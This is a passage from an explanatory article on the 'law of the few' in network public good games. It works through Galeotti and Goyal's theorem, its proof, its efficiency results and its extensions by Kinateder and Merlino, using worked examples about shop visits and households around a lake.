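# The law of the few in network public good games: when the share of active contributors vanishes as the population grows

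## Local public goods, links and what counts as a contributor

The law of the few is a claim from the economic theory of networks about how many members of a large group contribute something that others can use by paying for a link to the contributor. In *The Law of the Few*, Galeotti and Goyal (2010) modeled people who choose both how much to contribute and whom to link to. They proved that, among identical people, the contributors' share of the group tends to zero as the group grows. Later economists extended the model to people who differ in skill, taste and wealth, where the result depends a good deal on who counts as a contributor.

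The term "law of the few" comes from Malcolm Gladwell's book *The Tipping Point*, where it refers to the idea that a few exceptionally connected or knowledgeable people set off social epidemics. The theorem instead concerns the share of players who contribute in equilibrium, and those players can be identical.

### Ten neighbours and a washing machine

Suppose ten neighbours each want to buy the same washing machine. Shops charge anything from $300 to $420, every price is equally likely, and a buyer learns a shop's price only by going there. On average, the lowest price a buyer finds is $360 after one visit, $340 after two, $330 after three and $324 after four. The second visit therefore saves $20 on average, the third $10 and the fourth $6. If each visit costs $8 in time and fares, a buyer with nobody to ask stops after three.

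The example follows a remark in the working-paper version of the model, Galeotti and Goyal (2008), *The Law of the Few*, that effort can stand for draws from a distribution of prices. The information a buyer gets from the visits is a *local public good*, because it benefits the buyer and anyone with a link to the buyer, and one neighbour's use of it leaves no less for the next. The $8 for each visit is the *effort cost*, c. The three visits are the *stand-alone amount*, ŷ, which a person would produce with no links. A neighbour can also ask someone who has already been round the shops. Asking takes an evening, worth say $10, and the person who asks bears this *link cost*, k. *Free riding* means using what others produce instead of producing it oneself. Here it costs $10, while making the three visits would cost $24.

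In symbols, player i receives

$$\Pi_i = f\Big(x_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j\Big) - c\,x_i - \eta_i k,$$

where x_i is what i produces, N_i is the set of players who share a link with i, and η_i is the number of links i pays for. The function f gives the value of information. It rises throughout, but ever more slowly, and the stand-alone amount is the point at which one more unit is worth just what it costs: f′(ŷ) = c. In a numerical case that Galeotti and Goyal use, f(y) = ln(1 + y) and c = 1/2, so that 1/(1 + ŷ) = 1/2 and ŷ = 1. Effort in the model varies continuously, whereas shop visits come in whole numbers, but nothing in the example hangs on that.

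The formula rests on some strong assumptions. A neighbour's information counts as much as a player's own, which would be wrong if both had visited the same shops. Information also travels only one step, so someone who asks Ana learns what she found out herself but not what she heard from Ben. Finally, a link gives both players access to each other's information, whichever of them formed it, which economists call *two-way flow*. Under *one-way flow*, only the player who formed the link gains access, as when one person follows another's posts.

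A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose Ana visits three shops and the other nine players each pay $10 to ask her what she found. Ben, one of the nine, expects to spend $340, made up of $330 on the machine and $10 on asking. If he made the three visits himself instead, he would expect to spend $354. If he asked Ana and also visited a fourth shop, the visit would cost him $8 and save him $6. Ana expects to spend $354 and would be better off in Ben's place, but she can't gain by changing her own choice. Nobody else has visited a shop, so she has nobody worth asking, and skipping her third visit would save her $8 but lose her $10. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, and it would still be one if any of the other nine took Ana's role.

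This equilibrium is also *strict*, meaning that any player who changed their choice alone would be worse off. If asking cost exactly $8 and Carl had visited just one shop, a neighbour who asked Carl could have visited one more shop instead and got the same information at the same price. An equilibrium that includes such a link is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is not strict.

### When nobody chooses the network

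The 2010 model joined two lines of work, each of which left out half of the problem. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, took the links as given. Geography or friendship determines who hears from whom, links cost nothing, and people choose only how much to produce. They showed that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free ride. (The exception is the trivial network with no links, where everybody works alone.)

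*Heterogeneity and Networks* (Goyal, 2018) gives the conditions behind this. A player produces nothing if the neighbours' total output is at least ŷ, and otherwise produces exactly the shortfall. In an equilibrium where everyone produces either ŷ or nothing, two neighbours cannot both produce, because each would have reason to stop, and everyone who produces nothing must have at least one neighbour who produces. Graph theorists call a set of producers with these two properties a maximal independent set. Such a set can be built on any network by going through the players in any order and adding each one who has no link to anybody already added, so an equilibrium of this kind always exists. Research on public goods still builds on this correspondence; *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) credits Bramoullé and Kranton with the foundational framework for networks whose links run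 both ways.

Take twelve households around a lake, each of which talks only to the household on either side. Between one researching household and the next there must be at least one that does nothing, since two researchers cannot be neighbours. There can be at most two, since with three in a row the middle one would have nobody to ask. If m households do research, the ring therefore holds between 2m and 3m households altogether. Turned round, for a ring of n:

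$$\frac{n}{3} \le m \le \frac{n}{2}.$$

In a ring of twelve households, four to six do the research, and in a ring of 1,200 households, between 400 and 600 do. The share of active households stays between a third and a half however large the ring becomes.

In another equilibrium on the ring, every household visits one shop and hears about two more from its neighbours, for a total of three, so everyone is active. The active share is at least a third in every equilibrium, because each household must either produce something or have a neighbour who does, and one producer can serve at most itself and two others. The same argument applies to any fixed network in which nobody has more than d neighbours, where at least n/(d + 1) players must be active. The share therefore cannot vanish as n grows if d stays constant.

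The active share can vanish on some fixed networks. In a *star*, one central player (the hub) is linked to all the others (the spokes), who are not linked to each other. In one equilibrium, the hub produces ŷ and the spokes produce nothing, so the active share is 1/n. But Goyal points out that the same star has a second equilibrium, in which every spoke produces ŷ and the hub produces nothing, so the share is (n − 1)/n. Because the theory allows both outcomes on the same network, it does not imply the law of the few.

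Extra links also don't reliably reduce the number of producers. Bramoullé and Kranton found that a new link widens access but weakens the incentive to contribute, so people can be better off overall in a network with gaps. On the ring of twelve, suppose every third household does the research, four in all, and a new link then connects two researchers on opposite shores. One of them can now stop. Its two neighbours relied on it and have no other researcher to ask, so both must start, which raises the number of researching households from four to five.

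### When people choose their links

In Bala and Goyal's (2000) *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, people choose only which links to form. Each person can link to anyone without permission, and only the person who forms the link bears its cost. Goyal notes that hyperlinks, citations and Twitter follows work roughly like this.

People in that game exchange information they already hold. *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) restates the game so that each person starts with something worth V to whoever can reach it, and a link to someone also gives access to whatever that person reaches through their own links. Suppose nothing is lost along the way and a link costs less than V. Under one-way flow, the only strict equilibrium is then a cycle, in which each person pays for one link and the information travels all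 the way round. Under two-way flow, a star in which the hub pays for all the links is a strict equilibrium. If a spoke paid for its own link, the equilibrium would not be strict, because that spoke could link to another spoke instead and still reach everybody.

So large inequalities in connections can arise among people who start out the same. But the game can't be used to study how many people contribute, because it assumes that everyone holds the same amount of information. Bramoullé and Kranton's model can be used for this, but its players can't bypass their existing neighbours and link to someone better informed.

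In Galeotti and Goyal's model, people can both produce and form links. Suppose that in the lake example, four of the twelve households each make three visits, and any household can now ask any other for $10. Each of the four is spending $24 on information it could get from another for $10. Whichever household reconsiders first will stop making visits, then the next, until only one is left. Galeotti and Goyal prove in general that if a link costs less than producing the stand-alone amount (k < cŷ) and one player produces all of ŷ, then nobody else produces anything in equilibrium. On a ring of 1,200 households, where at least 400 had to be active before, one is now enough. The reversed star is no longer an equilibrium for the same reason, since spokes who each produce ŷ would rather link to one another.

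A large group can be expected to have few contributors only if people both choose their links and pay for them. If links were free, all n households could hear from each other and each do one nth of the research, so everybody would be active no matter how large n was. With twelve households, each would make a quarter of a shop visit, or $2 worth of effort, and nobody would pay $10 for a link to hear about that. If a link costs more than the whole stand-alone amount ($24 in the example), nobody forms any and everybody does their own research.

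### Three ways to count

In Galeotti and Goyal's theorem, contributors are the *active players*, those who produce any positive amount. This is the most demanding version of the law of the few, because even one shop visit makes someone a contributor.

In *Public Goods in Endogenous Networks*, Kinateder and Merlino let players differ in how cheaply they produce the good or how much they value it, and found that the number of active players then need not be bounded. Some may produce alone, while others may ask a well-informed neighbour and then add a little of their own because they want more than the neighbour has. Kinateder and Merlino therefore also counted *network contributors*, the players to whom at least one other player has chosen to link, and showed that their share does tend to zero as the population grows. As long as information travels only one step, all network contributors are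 active, since nobody pays to link to someone who has produced nothing.

*Free Riding in Networks* (Kinateder and Merlino, 2021) gives another way to count contributors, in a model where people divide a limited budget between links, the public good and private spending. In this model, the law of the few holds only for the share of players in the core, a group whose members all link to one another. The core consists of the players whose output would cost more to produce than a link costs. Two such players will always link, because each can get the other's output more cheaply through a link than by producing it. If a link costs k and a unit of effort costs c, the threshold is k/c. In the washing-machine example that is 10/8, or 1.25 visits, so a buyer who has been to two shops is above the threshold and a buyer who has been to one is not.

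The counts can lie very far apart. Imagine a town of 1,000 buyers with one-way flow. Ana visits three shops. Another 989 people ask her, and each of them also visits one shop. The remaining ten visit three shops each, ask nobody, and nobody asks them. (This is an exercise in counting. With the costs used above, the 989 would not bother with the extra visit.)

| Who counts as a contributor | Number in the town | Share |
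|---|---|---|
| Active players | 1,000 | 100% |
| Players who produce more than a link is worth | 11 | 1.1% |
| Network contributors | 1 | 0.1% |

When all players are identical and effort costs are linear, the same few people pass all three tests in any strict equilibrium of a large group, because everyone outside the core produces nothing and links to every core member. When players differ, the order of the last two rows can change. For example, someone whose own shop visit would cost $12 would pay $10 to hear about a single visit that cost Ben $8. Ben is then a network contributor, although what he produces, valued at his own costs, is worth less than a link.

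Galeotti and Goyal use the name "law of the few" for the empirical regularity that a large majority of people get most of their information from a very small subset of the group. This regularity concerns whom people rely on, so it is closer to the count of network contributors than to the count of active players in their theorem. The two counts can also differ in data. A forum's list of everyone who has ever posted an answer measures active players, and it can be long even when few people's answers are sought out by others, which is closer to a measure of network contributors.

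## The theorem for identical players and its proof

In the washing-machine example, Ana visits three shops and nine neighbours ask her what she found. Galeotti and Goyal's theorem describes every strict equilibrium of games like this one with n identical players, where n is at least three. All players choose simultaneously how much to produce and whom to link to. As before, a player's payoff is f(access), minus c for each unit the player produces, minus k for each link the player forms. *Access* is the player's own output plus the output of everyone who shares a link with the player.

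The function f is increasing and strictly concave, so each additional unit of access adds less value than the one before. The first bit of access is worth more than the cost of producing it (f′(0) > c), but once a player has enough, more is worth less than c. The stand-alone amount ŷ is therefore positive and finite.

Suppose that a link costs less than producing the stand-alone amount, so that k < cŷ. Then in every strict equilibrium:

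1. The outputs of all the players add up to ŷ.
2. The network is core-periphery. The core players all produce something and all share links with each other. Everyone else produces nothing and pays for a link to each core player.
3. For given c and k, the share of active players tends to zero as n grows.

This is Proposition 3.2 in Galeotti and Goyal's April 2008 draft. In the abstract of the published article, they state the result for every "robust" equilibrium. In a lecture at Oxford, Goyal (2017) stated it for any Nash equilibrium, which is too broad because total output can exceed ŷ when some players are indifferent about their links.

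In the lecture, Goyal introduced equilibrium as the pattern people settle into after trial and error. The theorem shows what such a pattern must look like if a group reaches one, but it doesn't show that groups do. In the draft, Galeotti and Goyal list how choices develop over time as a subject for further work.

### How much access each player has

The first step concerns only effort and carries over from fixed networks. Each player produces just enough to make up any shortfall from ŷ. In equilibrium, everyone therefore has access to at least ŷ, and active players have access to exactly ŷ. Inactive players can have access to more, because they have no effort to cut.

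### What a link has to deliver

Suppose Ben pays for a link to Ana. He could drop the link and produce Ana's amount, x_A, himself. His access would stay the same, his effort cost would rise by c·x_A, and he would save k. In a strict equilibrium this change must leave him worse off, so c·x_A > k, or

$$x_A > \frac{k}{c}.$$

Anyone who receives a link therefore produces more than k/c, the threshold of 1.25 visits in the washing-machine example. This holds whether or not Ben produces anything himself.

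### Why the active players all share links

The third step is central to the proof. Goyal explained in the lecture that if one person finds a link to Ana worth forming, so should everyone else, since her information is worth just as much to them. All the active players would then be linked to Ana, and by the same reasoning to each other.

This intuition is right but incomplete. A link to Ana saves Ben the full cost of her output only if he would otherwise produce at least that much himself. Suppose Ana produces 0.5 and a link costs as much as producing 0.2. A player who produces 0.6 gains by linking to her and cutting his own output to 0.1. If Ben produces only 0.1, he can cut only 0.1. The remaining 0.4 would raise his access above ŷ, where further information is worth less to him than it costs to produce, so the link may not be worth its cost.

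Galeotti and Goyal close the gap in the draft's appendix by characterizing every Nash equilibrium and then discarding those in which some player is indifferent. If only strict equilibria matter, a shorter argument is enough.

The proof first shows that in a strict equilibrium, any two players who each produce at least k/c must share a link. Suppose Ana and Carl both produce that much and have no link, and that Ana produces at least as much as Carl. She could link to him and cut her own output by the amount he produces. Her access would not change, the link would cost her k, and she would save at least k in effort. She would be no worse off, but in a strict equilibrium any change of strategy must leave her worse off.

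Now suppose somebody pays for a link to Ana, and Ben is active but has no link with her. Because Ana receives a link, she produces more than k/c. Ben must then produce less than k/c, or the two would share a link. So nobody pays for a link to Ben, and he gets the good from others only through links he pays for himself. He must have at least one, since he needs access to ŷ and produces less than that on his own.

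Suppose one of these links goes to Carl. If Carl produced no more than Ana, Ben could switch the link from Carl to Ana and be no worse off, so Carl must produce more than Ana. Both then produce more than k/c, and they share a link. The same is true of everyone else Ben pays to link to. Ana therefore has access to everything that reaches Ben from other people, and she produces more than he does. Ben is active, so his access is exactly ŷ, and hers must be above ŷ. But Ana is also active, so her access must be exactly ŷ. This contradiction shows that Ben and Ana share a link.

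Anyone who receives a link thus shares a link with every active player, so their access is the output of the whole group, which equals ŷ. There is always at least one such person, because without links everybody would spend cŷ to produce the stand-alone amount, and any of them could get the same information for less by forming a link.

The shape of the network follows from the total. Everyone needs access to at least ŷ, and the group produces only ŷ, so everyone must be linked to every active player. The active players are therefore all linked to one another and form the core. Each inactive player is linked to every core player and pays for those links, since nobody pays to link to someone who produces nothing. For the same reason, inactive players don't link to each other.

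### The ceiling on the number of active players

Let m be the number of active players, and suppose that at least one player is inactive. That player pays for a link to every active player, so each of the m produces more than k/c. Together they produce ŷ, so m·k/c < ŷ, which gives

$$m < \frac{c\hat{y}}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is the cost of the stand-alone amount divided by the cost of a link. It does not contain n, and Goyal pointed out in the lecture that its derivation does not use the number of people. As the group grows, it adds people outside the core while the bound stays the same, so the active share m/n tends to zero.

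Galeotti and Goyal give this ceiling as cŷ/k in the main text of the draft, but as cŷ/k + 1 in the appendix. The added 1 allows for an active player to whom nobody links. Any two active players share a link, which one of them formed, so at most one active player can have no incoming link. That player can produce less than k/c, because nobody has to find a link to them worthwhile.

There can be one more active player than there are network contributors only when everybody is active, since an inactive player would pay for a link to each active one. The other n − 1 players must then each produce more than k/c, so n − 1 must be less than cŷ/k. In any larger group somebody is inactive, so the ceiling without the extra player applies.

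The ceiling cannot be lowered, because a strict equilibrium with m active players exists in a larger group for every whole number m below cŷ/k. In this equilibrium, each active player produces ŷ/m. This is more than k/c, so linking to an active player costs strictly less than producing the same amount oneself. If a link costs more than half as much as producing the stand-alone amount, the ceiling is below two, and the star with a single producer is the only strict equilibrium.

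The theorem also leaves open which of the identical players end up in the core. (In the draft, Galeotti and Goyal show that a slight cost advantage for one player is enough to settle who becomes the hub.)

### An example with logarithmic benefits

Suppose again that f(y) = ln(1 + y), c = 1/2 and ŷ = 1, and that a link costs k = 0.1. The stand-alone amount costs 0.5 to produce. Each player who receives a link must produce more than k/c = 0.2, and there must be fewer than 0.5/0.1 = 5 active players. In any group of six or more, at most four players are therefore active.

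Four active players could each produce 0.25. A player outside the core would then pay 0.4 to link to all four. With three links, this player would have to produce the missing 0.25, for a total cost of 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425. With no links, the cost would be 0.5. Linking to all four is strictly cheaper than any other choice.

With five active players producing 0.2 each, a link would cost 0.1 and save exactly 0.1 in effort. Players would be indifferent between linking to the fifth producer and producing that 0.2 themselves, so the equilibrium would not be strict. Active players need not produce equal amounts. For example, three could produce 0.21 each and a fourth 0.37.

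Four active players make up 50% of a group of eight, 4% of a group of 100 and 0.04% of a group of 10,000. These are the highest possible shares. In the star with one producer, the shares are 12.5%, 1% and 0.01%.

An example with five players shows where the extra one in the appendix comes from. Four players produce 0.22 each, and the fifth produces the remaining 0.12 and pays for links to the other four. These links give the other four access to the 0.12 for free. None of them would pay 0.1 for a link to get it, because producing 0.12 costs only 0.06. All five players are therefore active, but only four are network contributors. If a sixth player joined, this player would have to produce the last 0.12 or pay for a link to get it, and producing it is cheaper. The arrangement would then no longer be an equilibrium with a total output of 1, and at least two of the six players have to be inactive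 in any strict equilibrium.

The ceiling is lower in the washing-machine example. The stand-alone amount, three visits, costs $24 and a link costs $10, so fewer than 2.4 people can be active. If effort could vary continuously, two people could make one and a half visits each. But visits come in whole numbers, so anyone worth asking must have made at least two. Two such people would make at least four visits between them, more than the stand-alone three, so Ana is the only active person.

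### Which equilibrium is best for the group

The strict equilibria differ a good deal in the sum of all players' payoffs, which Galeotti and Goyal use to compare them. In every strict equilibrium, each player's access is ŷ and the total cost of effort is cŷ, so the sums differ only because of the number of links. A star has n − 1 links, the fewest that can connect everybody, and according to Proposition 3.4 of the draft it is the most efficient equilibrium.

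For the logarithmic example with 100 players and equal outputs within the core, the figures are as follows.

| Active players | Output of each | Links | Payoff outside the core | Average payoff in the core | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 58.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 197 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 49.1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 294 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 39.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 390 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 29.8 |

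Spreading the work over four people halves the group's total payoff, because each of the 96 others must then pay for four links to get the same information. So among the equilibria, the group does best in those with the fewest active players.

As Goyal notes in the 2018 chapter, the hub of a star receives f(ŷ) − cŷ and each spoke receives f(ŷ) − k, so the person with the most connections has the lowest payoff. The hub is exactly as well off as a person with no links. With several core players, the core can have higher payoffs than the rest, because each core player gets the output of the others and pays for only some of the links. In the example, core players do better on average than the rest once there are three of them.

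### How much the group should produce

Even the best equilibrium is much worse than what the group could achieve. In equilibrium, everyone outside the core has access to ŷ, the amount each would have produced alone. Links make information easier to get, but nobody ends up better informed than a person with no links, however many people could benefit from more information. In the lecture, Goyal called this outcome "incredibly inefficient" and related it to the question of whether voters inform themselves well enough.

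The reason lies in how the hub decides when to stop. The hub weighs the value of one more unit to itself, f′(y), against the cost c. But the extra unit also reaches the n − 1 spokes, so its value to the group is n·f′(y). The sum of payoffs is highest when the hub produces an amount ỹ at which

$$n f'(\tilde{y}) = c.$$

Because f is concave, output must rise above ŷ for f′ to fall to c/n. Galeotti and Goyal prove in Proposition 3.5 that a star with this output is the best possible arrangement as long as links are not too expensive. Because the cost per unit is constant, one producer can supply any given amount at the same production cost as several, and needs fewer links to reach everybody.

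Splitting the group into two separate stars is never best either. If the two stars have the same size and output, moving all the spokes of the second star to the first leaves everyone's access, the number of links and the total effort unchanged. But the hub of the second star now produces for itself alone, so the group gains if it cuts back.

In the logarithmic example, the condition becomes n/(1 + ỹ) = 1/2, so ỹ = 2n − 1. Equilibrium output is 1 in a group of any size.

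| Players | Equilibrium output | Efficient output | Share of the possible gain that the best equilibrium achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 15 | 23% |
| 100 | 1 | 199 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 19,999 | 5% |

The last column compares two gains, both measured from the total payoff when everyone works alone. With 100 players, the total payoff is 19.3 when everyone works alone, 58.9 in the equilibrium star and 420.4 in the efficient star. The equilibrium star, which has one producer, is a large improvement on working alone, but it achieves only about a tenth of the possible gain, and this fraction shrinks as the group grows.

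The shortfall grows with the size of the group because efficient output rises while equilibrium output stays the same. How fast it grows depends on f. With logarithmic benefits, efficient output rises almost in proportion to the size of the group. It rises more slowly in the price example, because no shop charges less than $300, which limits the value of further visits. For the ten neighbours, the best number of shop visits is 11, compared with Ana's three. The eight extra visits would cost $64 and lower the expected price from $330 to $310, saving the neighbours $200 in total. For 1,000 buyers, the best number is 121, so the efficient number of visits rises roughly with the square root of the number of buyers.

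### Why the hub does not produce more

The efficient star would impose a large loss on the hub. With 100 players in the logarithmic example, the hub would produce 199 units at a cost of 99.5 and end up with a payoff of −94.2, while each spoke would receive 5.2. The star is still efficient because efficiency here depends only on the sum of payoffs, not on who gains and who loses. Goyal described this measure in the lecture as very simplistic.

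Each spoke gains about 4.6 when the hub moves from equilibrium output to efficient output, and a payment of about 0.95 from each would cover the hub's loss. But the model has no contracts that tie payments to the hub's output, which this compensation would require.

Giving the hub k for each link does not make it produce more. Galeotti and Goyal consider a version in which k is a gift from the person who forms the link to the person who receives it. In the star with 100 players, the hub would then collect 9.9 from the spokes and be much better off than any of them. It would still produce only 1, because all players choose at the same time and the hub receives the gifts however much it produces. The equilibria are therefore the same as before, although the hub is no longer the worst off.

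Groups can also have too few links. When a link costs more than cŷ, nobody forms one, even though a link to a hub that produced the efficient amount would be worth much more than cŷ. In the logarithmic example with 100 players, links disappear in equilibrium once they cost more than 0.5, but the efficient star is better for the group than isolation until a link costs about 4.15. Between these two costs, everyone works alone, and the group has too little information and too few links. Above 4.15, working alone is also best for the group.

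This underprovision arises because more effort would still benefit someone. Galeotti and Goyal also study a case in which effort beyond one player's contribution benefits no one. Suppose the players only need to know whether a bridge is open. One person can find out at a cost of c, knowing is worth 1 to each player, and there is nothing further to learn. If k < c < 1, every equilibrium is a star in which the hub finds out and everyone else asks the hub. The active share is 1/n, so the law of the few still holds for active players, but the equilibrium is now also efficient because the hub has found out everything anyone could use.

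## Strict equilibrium, the price of a link and other conditions of the proof

The theorem covers only strict equilibria, in which nobody is indifferent between two choices. In some non-strict equilibria, everybody is active, however large the group.

### Pairs in which both people produce

Suppose that c = 1, k = 0.7 and the stand-alone amount ŷ is 1, as it is for the benefit function f(y) = 2 ln(1 + y). An even number of people form pairs. In each pair, one person, Ana, produces 0.7, while her partner, Ben, produces 0.3 and pays for a link to her. Galeotti and Goyal draw this arrangement for eight people, but it is a Nash equilibrium for any even number.

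Nobody produces more than 0.7, so a link, which costs 0.7, never gives access to more than 0.7 units. A unit of access therefore costs at least 1, whether a player produces it or pays for a link. At that price, everybody wants exactly 1 unit in total. Ben gets nothing for free, so he can do no better than spend 1 on 1 unit, which he does by spending 0.7 on the link and 0.3 on effort. Ana gets 0.3 for free through Ben's link and spends 0.7 on the rest. The argument holds for any number of pairs.

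In a group of 1,000, everyone is then active and half are network contributors, so the law of the few fails by either measure. The group produces 500 units in total, instead of the single unit in a strict equilibrium.

The equilibrium is not strict, because Ben would do equally well if he dropped his link and produced 1 himself. Ana would do equally well if she stopped producing and paid for a link to someone in another pair who produces 0.7.

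If the number of people is odd, someone is left without a partner. If that person produces 1 alone, Ben would rather link to them than to Ana. If they instead produce 0.3 and link to Ana, as Ben does, she cuts her output to 0.4, which is too little to justify a link to her.

### The general form of these equilibria

In Proposition 3.1 of the draft, Galeotti and Goyal describe every equilibrium in which total output exceeds ŷ. In each, the largest producers make exactly k/c, so a link to one of them costs the same as producing that amount oneself.

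In one family, every active player produces k/c and has links with the same number of other active players. Any inactive players each pay for enough links to reach ŷ. This is possible only if ŷ is an exact multiple of k/c. The lake households are an example if asking a neighbour costs $8, the same as a shop visit. Each household visits one shop, pays to ask the neighbour on its left and hears from the neighbour on its right for free. Each then knows three prices, and all 1,200 households in a ring are active even though each could link to anyone.

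In the other family, everybody is active and there are two levels of output. High producers make k/c each. Each low producer links to as many high producers as possible without their combined output exceeding ŷ, and produces the remainder. This family does not require the link price to take a special value, and it includes the pairs. In another of Galeotti and Goyal's examples, with ŷ = 1 and k/c = 5/11, two people produce 5/11 each, and six others produce 1/11 each and link to both of them.

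A high producer gains by cutting back once too many low producers are attached to it. The limit is one in the pairs and six in the group of eight, so larger groups need proportionally more high producers. With the numbers from the group of eight, at least a quarter of the players must be network contributors, however large the group is.

### Should ties count?

A single change can break up the pairs. Suppose Ben drops his link and produces 1, which leaves him no worse off. Anybody can now get a full unit from him for 0.7. Ana, who has lost Ben's 0.3, would rather link to him than produce 1. In the other pairs, people who were spending 1 on their unit can now have it for 0.7, and people who were spending 0.7 to produce 0.7 can get 1 for the same money. As they revise their choices, everybody else links to Ben and stops producing, which turns the pairs into a star.

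Small differences between people have a similar effect. Suppose producing costs Ana slightly less, so that she wants 1.01 units while Ben still wants 1. Both have access to the same total, so they can't both be content while both produce. Ana tops the total up to 1.01, Ben cuts back by 0.01, and so on until Ben produces nothing. In *Public Goods in Endogenous Networks*, Kinateder and Merlino consider only strict equilibria, arguing that small differences in costs or tastes break ties.

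But not every small change does so. Kinateder and Merlino (2022), in *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation*, point out that changing the link price may only shift the tie. If k rises from 0.7 to 0.71, the pairs have a new equilibrium with outputs of 0.71 and 0.29. In their own example, one player wants 4 units and four want 3, and the outcome without a core remains an equilibrium for every link cost between c/2 and c.

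Some differences between people even turn a tie into a strict preference. In an example from *Public Goods in Endogenous Networks*, two people produce at a cost of about 0.60 per unit and six at about 0.83. The two low-cost producers produce about 0.54 each and have no link with each other. The other six produce about 0.37 each and link to both. This is a strict equilibrium for link costs between about 0.33 and 0.44, because producing another 0.53 costs a low-cost producer 0.32 but costs one of the others 0.44. Galeotti and Goyal's group of eight has the same network shape, but its equilibrium is not strict when everyone is identical. Kinateder and Merlino conclude that it may be wrong to require strictness when people are identical.

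This objection is weaker for large populations, because the example can't be repeated to keep the share of network contributors high. Two such groups of eight could not form a strict equilibrium together, even with different costs. If the hubs in one group produced more than those in the other, people would move their links to the more productive hubs. If the hubs in both groups produced the same amount, people would be indifferent about where to link.

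In *Free Riding in Networks*, Kinateder and Merlino use a weaker condition than strictness. They call an equilibrium *sociable* if anyone who is indifferent about forming a link forms it. Every strict equilibrium is sociable, but the pairs are not, because Ana would have to link to another producer of 0.7. For identical people, the ceiling barely changes, since the core can have at most cŷ/k members instead of fewer than cŷ/k. In the logarithmic example with a link cost of 0.1, five people can produce 0.2 each, whereas strictness allowed only four active players.

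Sociability is still an assumption about what people do when they are indifferent about a link. The opposite assumption, that they drop the link, would also break the pairs, because Ben would drop his. The pairs last only if, when indifferent, Ben chooses to have a link and Ana chooses not to. That makes them a poor prediction for a large group, though they are still Nash equilibria.

### What happens as links get dearer or cheaper

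The theorem also assumes that k is below cŷ. If k is higher, nobody pays for a link, because nobody produces more than ŷ in equilibrium and producing ŷ oneself is cheaper. Everybody is then active and nobody is a network contributor. This equilibrium is strict, unlike the pairs.

The number of active players therefore jumps at k = cŷ. The strict equilibria below are for a group of 1,000 with the logarithmic benefits used earlier, where cŷ = 0.5.

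| Link cost | Number of active players |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 49 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 499 |
| 0.0001 | 1 to 1,000 |

When the link cost is very low, an equilibrium can have many active people, but the star with one producer is still an equilibrium at every link cost below 0.5.

Galeotti and Goyal hold f, c and k fixed as the group grows. If link costs fall with group size, say because a larger group builds a better directory, the result depends on how fast they fall. Write k_n for the link cost in a group of n. Dividing the ceiling by n gives

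$$\frac{m}{n} < \frac{c\hat{y}}{n\,k_n}.$$

The active share must tend to zero if n·k_n, roughly the cost of linking to everybody, grows without limit. In the logarithmic example, if k_n = 1/n, then n·k_n stays at 1 and just under half the group can be active (49 people out of 100, or 4,999 out of 10,000). If k_n = 1/√n, the maximum number of active people rises from 4 in a group of 100 to 49 in a group of 10,000 and 499 in a group of a million, but their share falls from 4% to 0.05%. These figures are calculated from the bound and go beyond the theorem.

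Letting people pay for part of a link makes less difference. Kinateder and Merlino's 2022 model lets a player pay, for example, a fifth of k for access to a fifth of someone's output. The price per unit is the same as for a full link, so the threshold stays at k/c, and they find that Galeotti and Goyal's result for identical players still holds. Partial links do simplify the reasoning, because when Ana produces 0.5 and Ben needs only 0.1, Ben no longer has to choose between a whole link and none.

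### When one person's effort is enough

Ties matter much less if effort is all or nothing, as in the bridge example, where a second check adds nothing. Economists call this a *best-shot game*.

Suppose k is below c and two people check. Neither can be linked to anyone else who checks, because then they would not check themselves. Each therefore pays c for what they could get from the other for k, so each would rather ask. That leaves only the star with one active player, who makes up 1/n of the group.

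Galeotti and Goyal prove this for every Nash equilibrium, strict or not. An arrangement like the pairs would require someone to combine a link with a little effort of their own, which is impossible here. A link to the person who checks replaces a whole check, so people can be indifferent only if k equals c exactly. If k is above c, everybody checks for themselves. This is also efficient, so it isn't always wasteful for everyone to be active.

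### If only the person who pays gains access

Galeotti and Goyal show how to adapt the theorem's equilibria to one-way flow. Outputs stay the same, and each core player forms a link to every other core player. The star with one producer needs no change and is an equilibrium whenever k is below cŷ.

The earlier proof carries over to strict equilibria with identical players. For the same reason as before, any two people who each produce at least k/c must be linked, but now each has to pay for a link to the other. The same comparison of Ben's access with Ana's shows that every active player links to everyone who receives a link. Those who receive links have access only to one another's output, so their outputs add up to ŷ. Everyone else already has ŷ through links and produces nothing.

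Active players and network contributors are therefore the same people, and there are fewer than cŷ/k of them in a group of any size. Small groups can no longer have the extra active player that was possible under two-way flow, because that player's output reached the others only because links worked in both directions.

One-way flow also makes core players worse off than everyone else. With m core players, an outsider pays for m links, while a core player pays for m − 1 links and produces an amount that costs more than a link. In the logarithmic example with four active players and a link cost of 0.1, each core player receives 0.27 and everyone else receives 0.29. Under two-way flow, the core players averaged 0.42.

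Strictness is still necessary. Suppose that ŷ = 1, c = 1 and k = 0.4. Ana produces 0.6 and pays for a link to Ben. Everyone else, including Ben, produces 0.4 and pays for a link to Ana. All have access to 1 unit. A link to Ana provides 0.6 units for 0.4, but any other way of getting the good costs at least 1 per unit. This is a Nash equilibrium in a group of any size. The law of the few fails for active players because everybody is active, but it holds for network contributors because only Ana and Ben are network contributors.

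### Would people reach such an equilibrium?

In the game where people choose only links, Bala and Goyal found that repeated individual choices lead rapidly to an equilibrium network in a variety of circumstances. When the network is fixed and people choose only effort, some sequences of best responses also reach an equilibrium. But economists know very little about how long this takes, according to *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026).

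Kinateder and Merlino (2021), in *The Evolution of Networks and Local Public Good Provision*, study a process in which both links and effort change. They use different payoffs from Galeotti and Goyal's. For identical players,

$$U_i = f(x_i) + \sum_{j \in N_i} h(x_i + x_j) - c\,x_i - \eta_i k.$$

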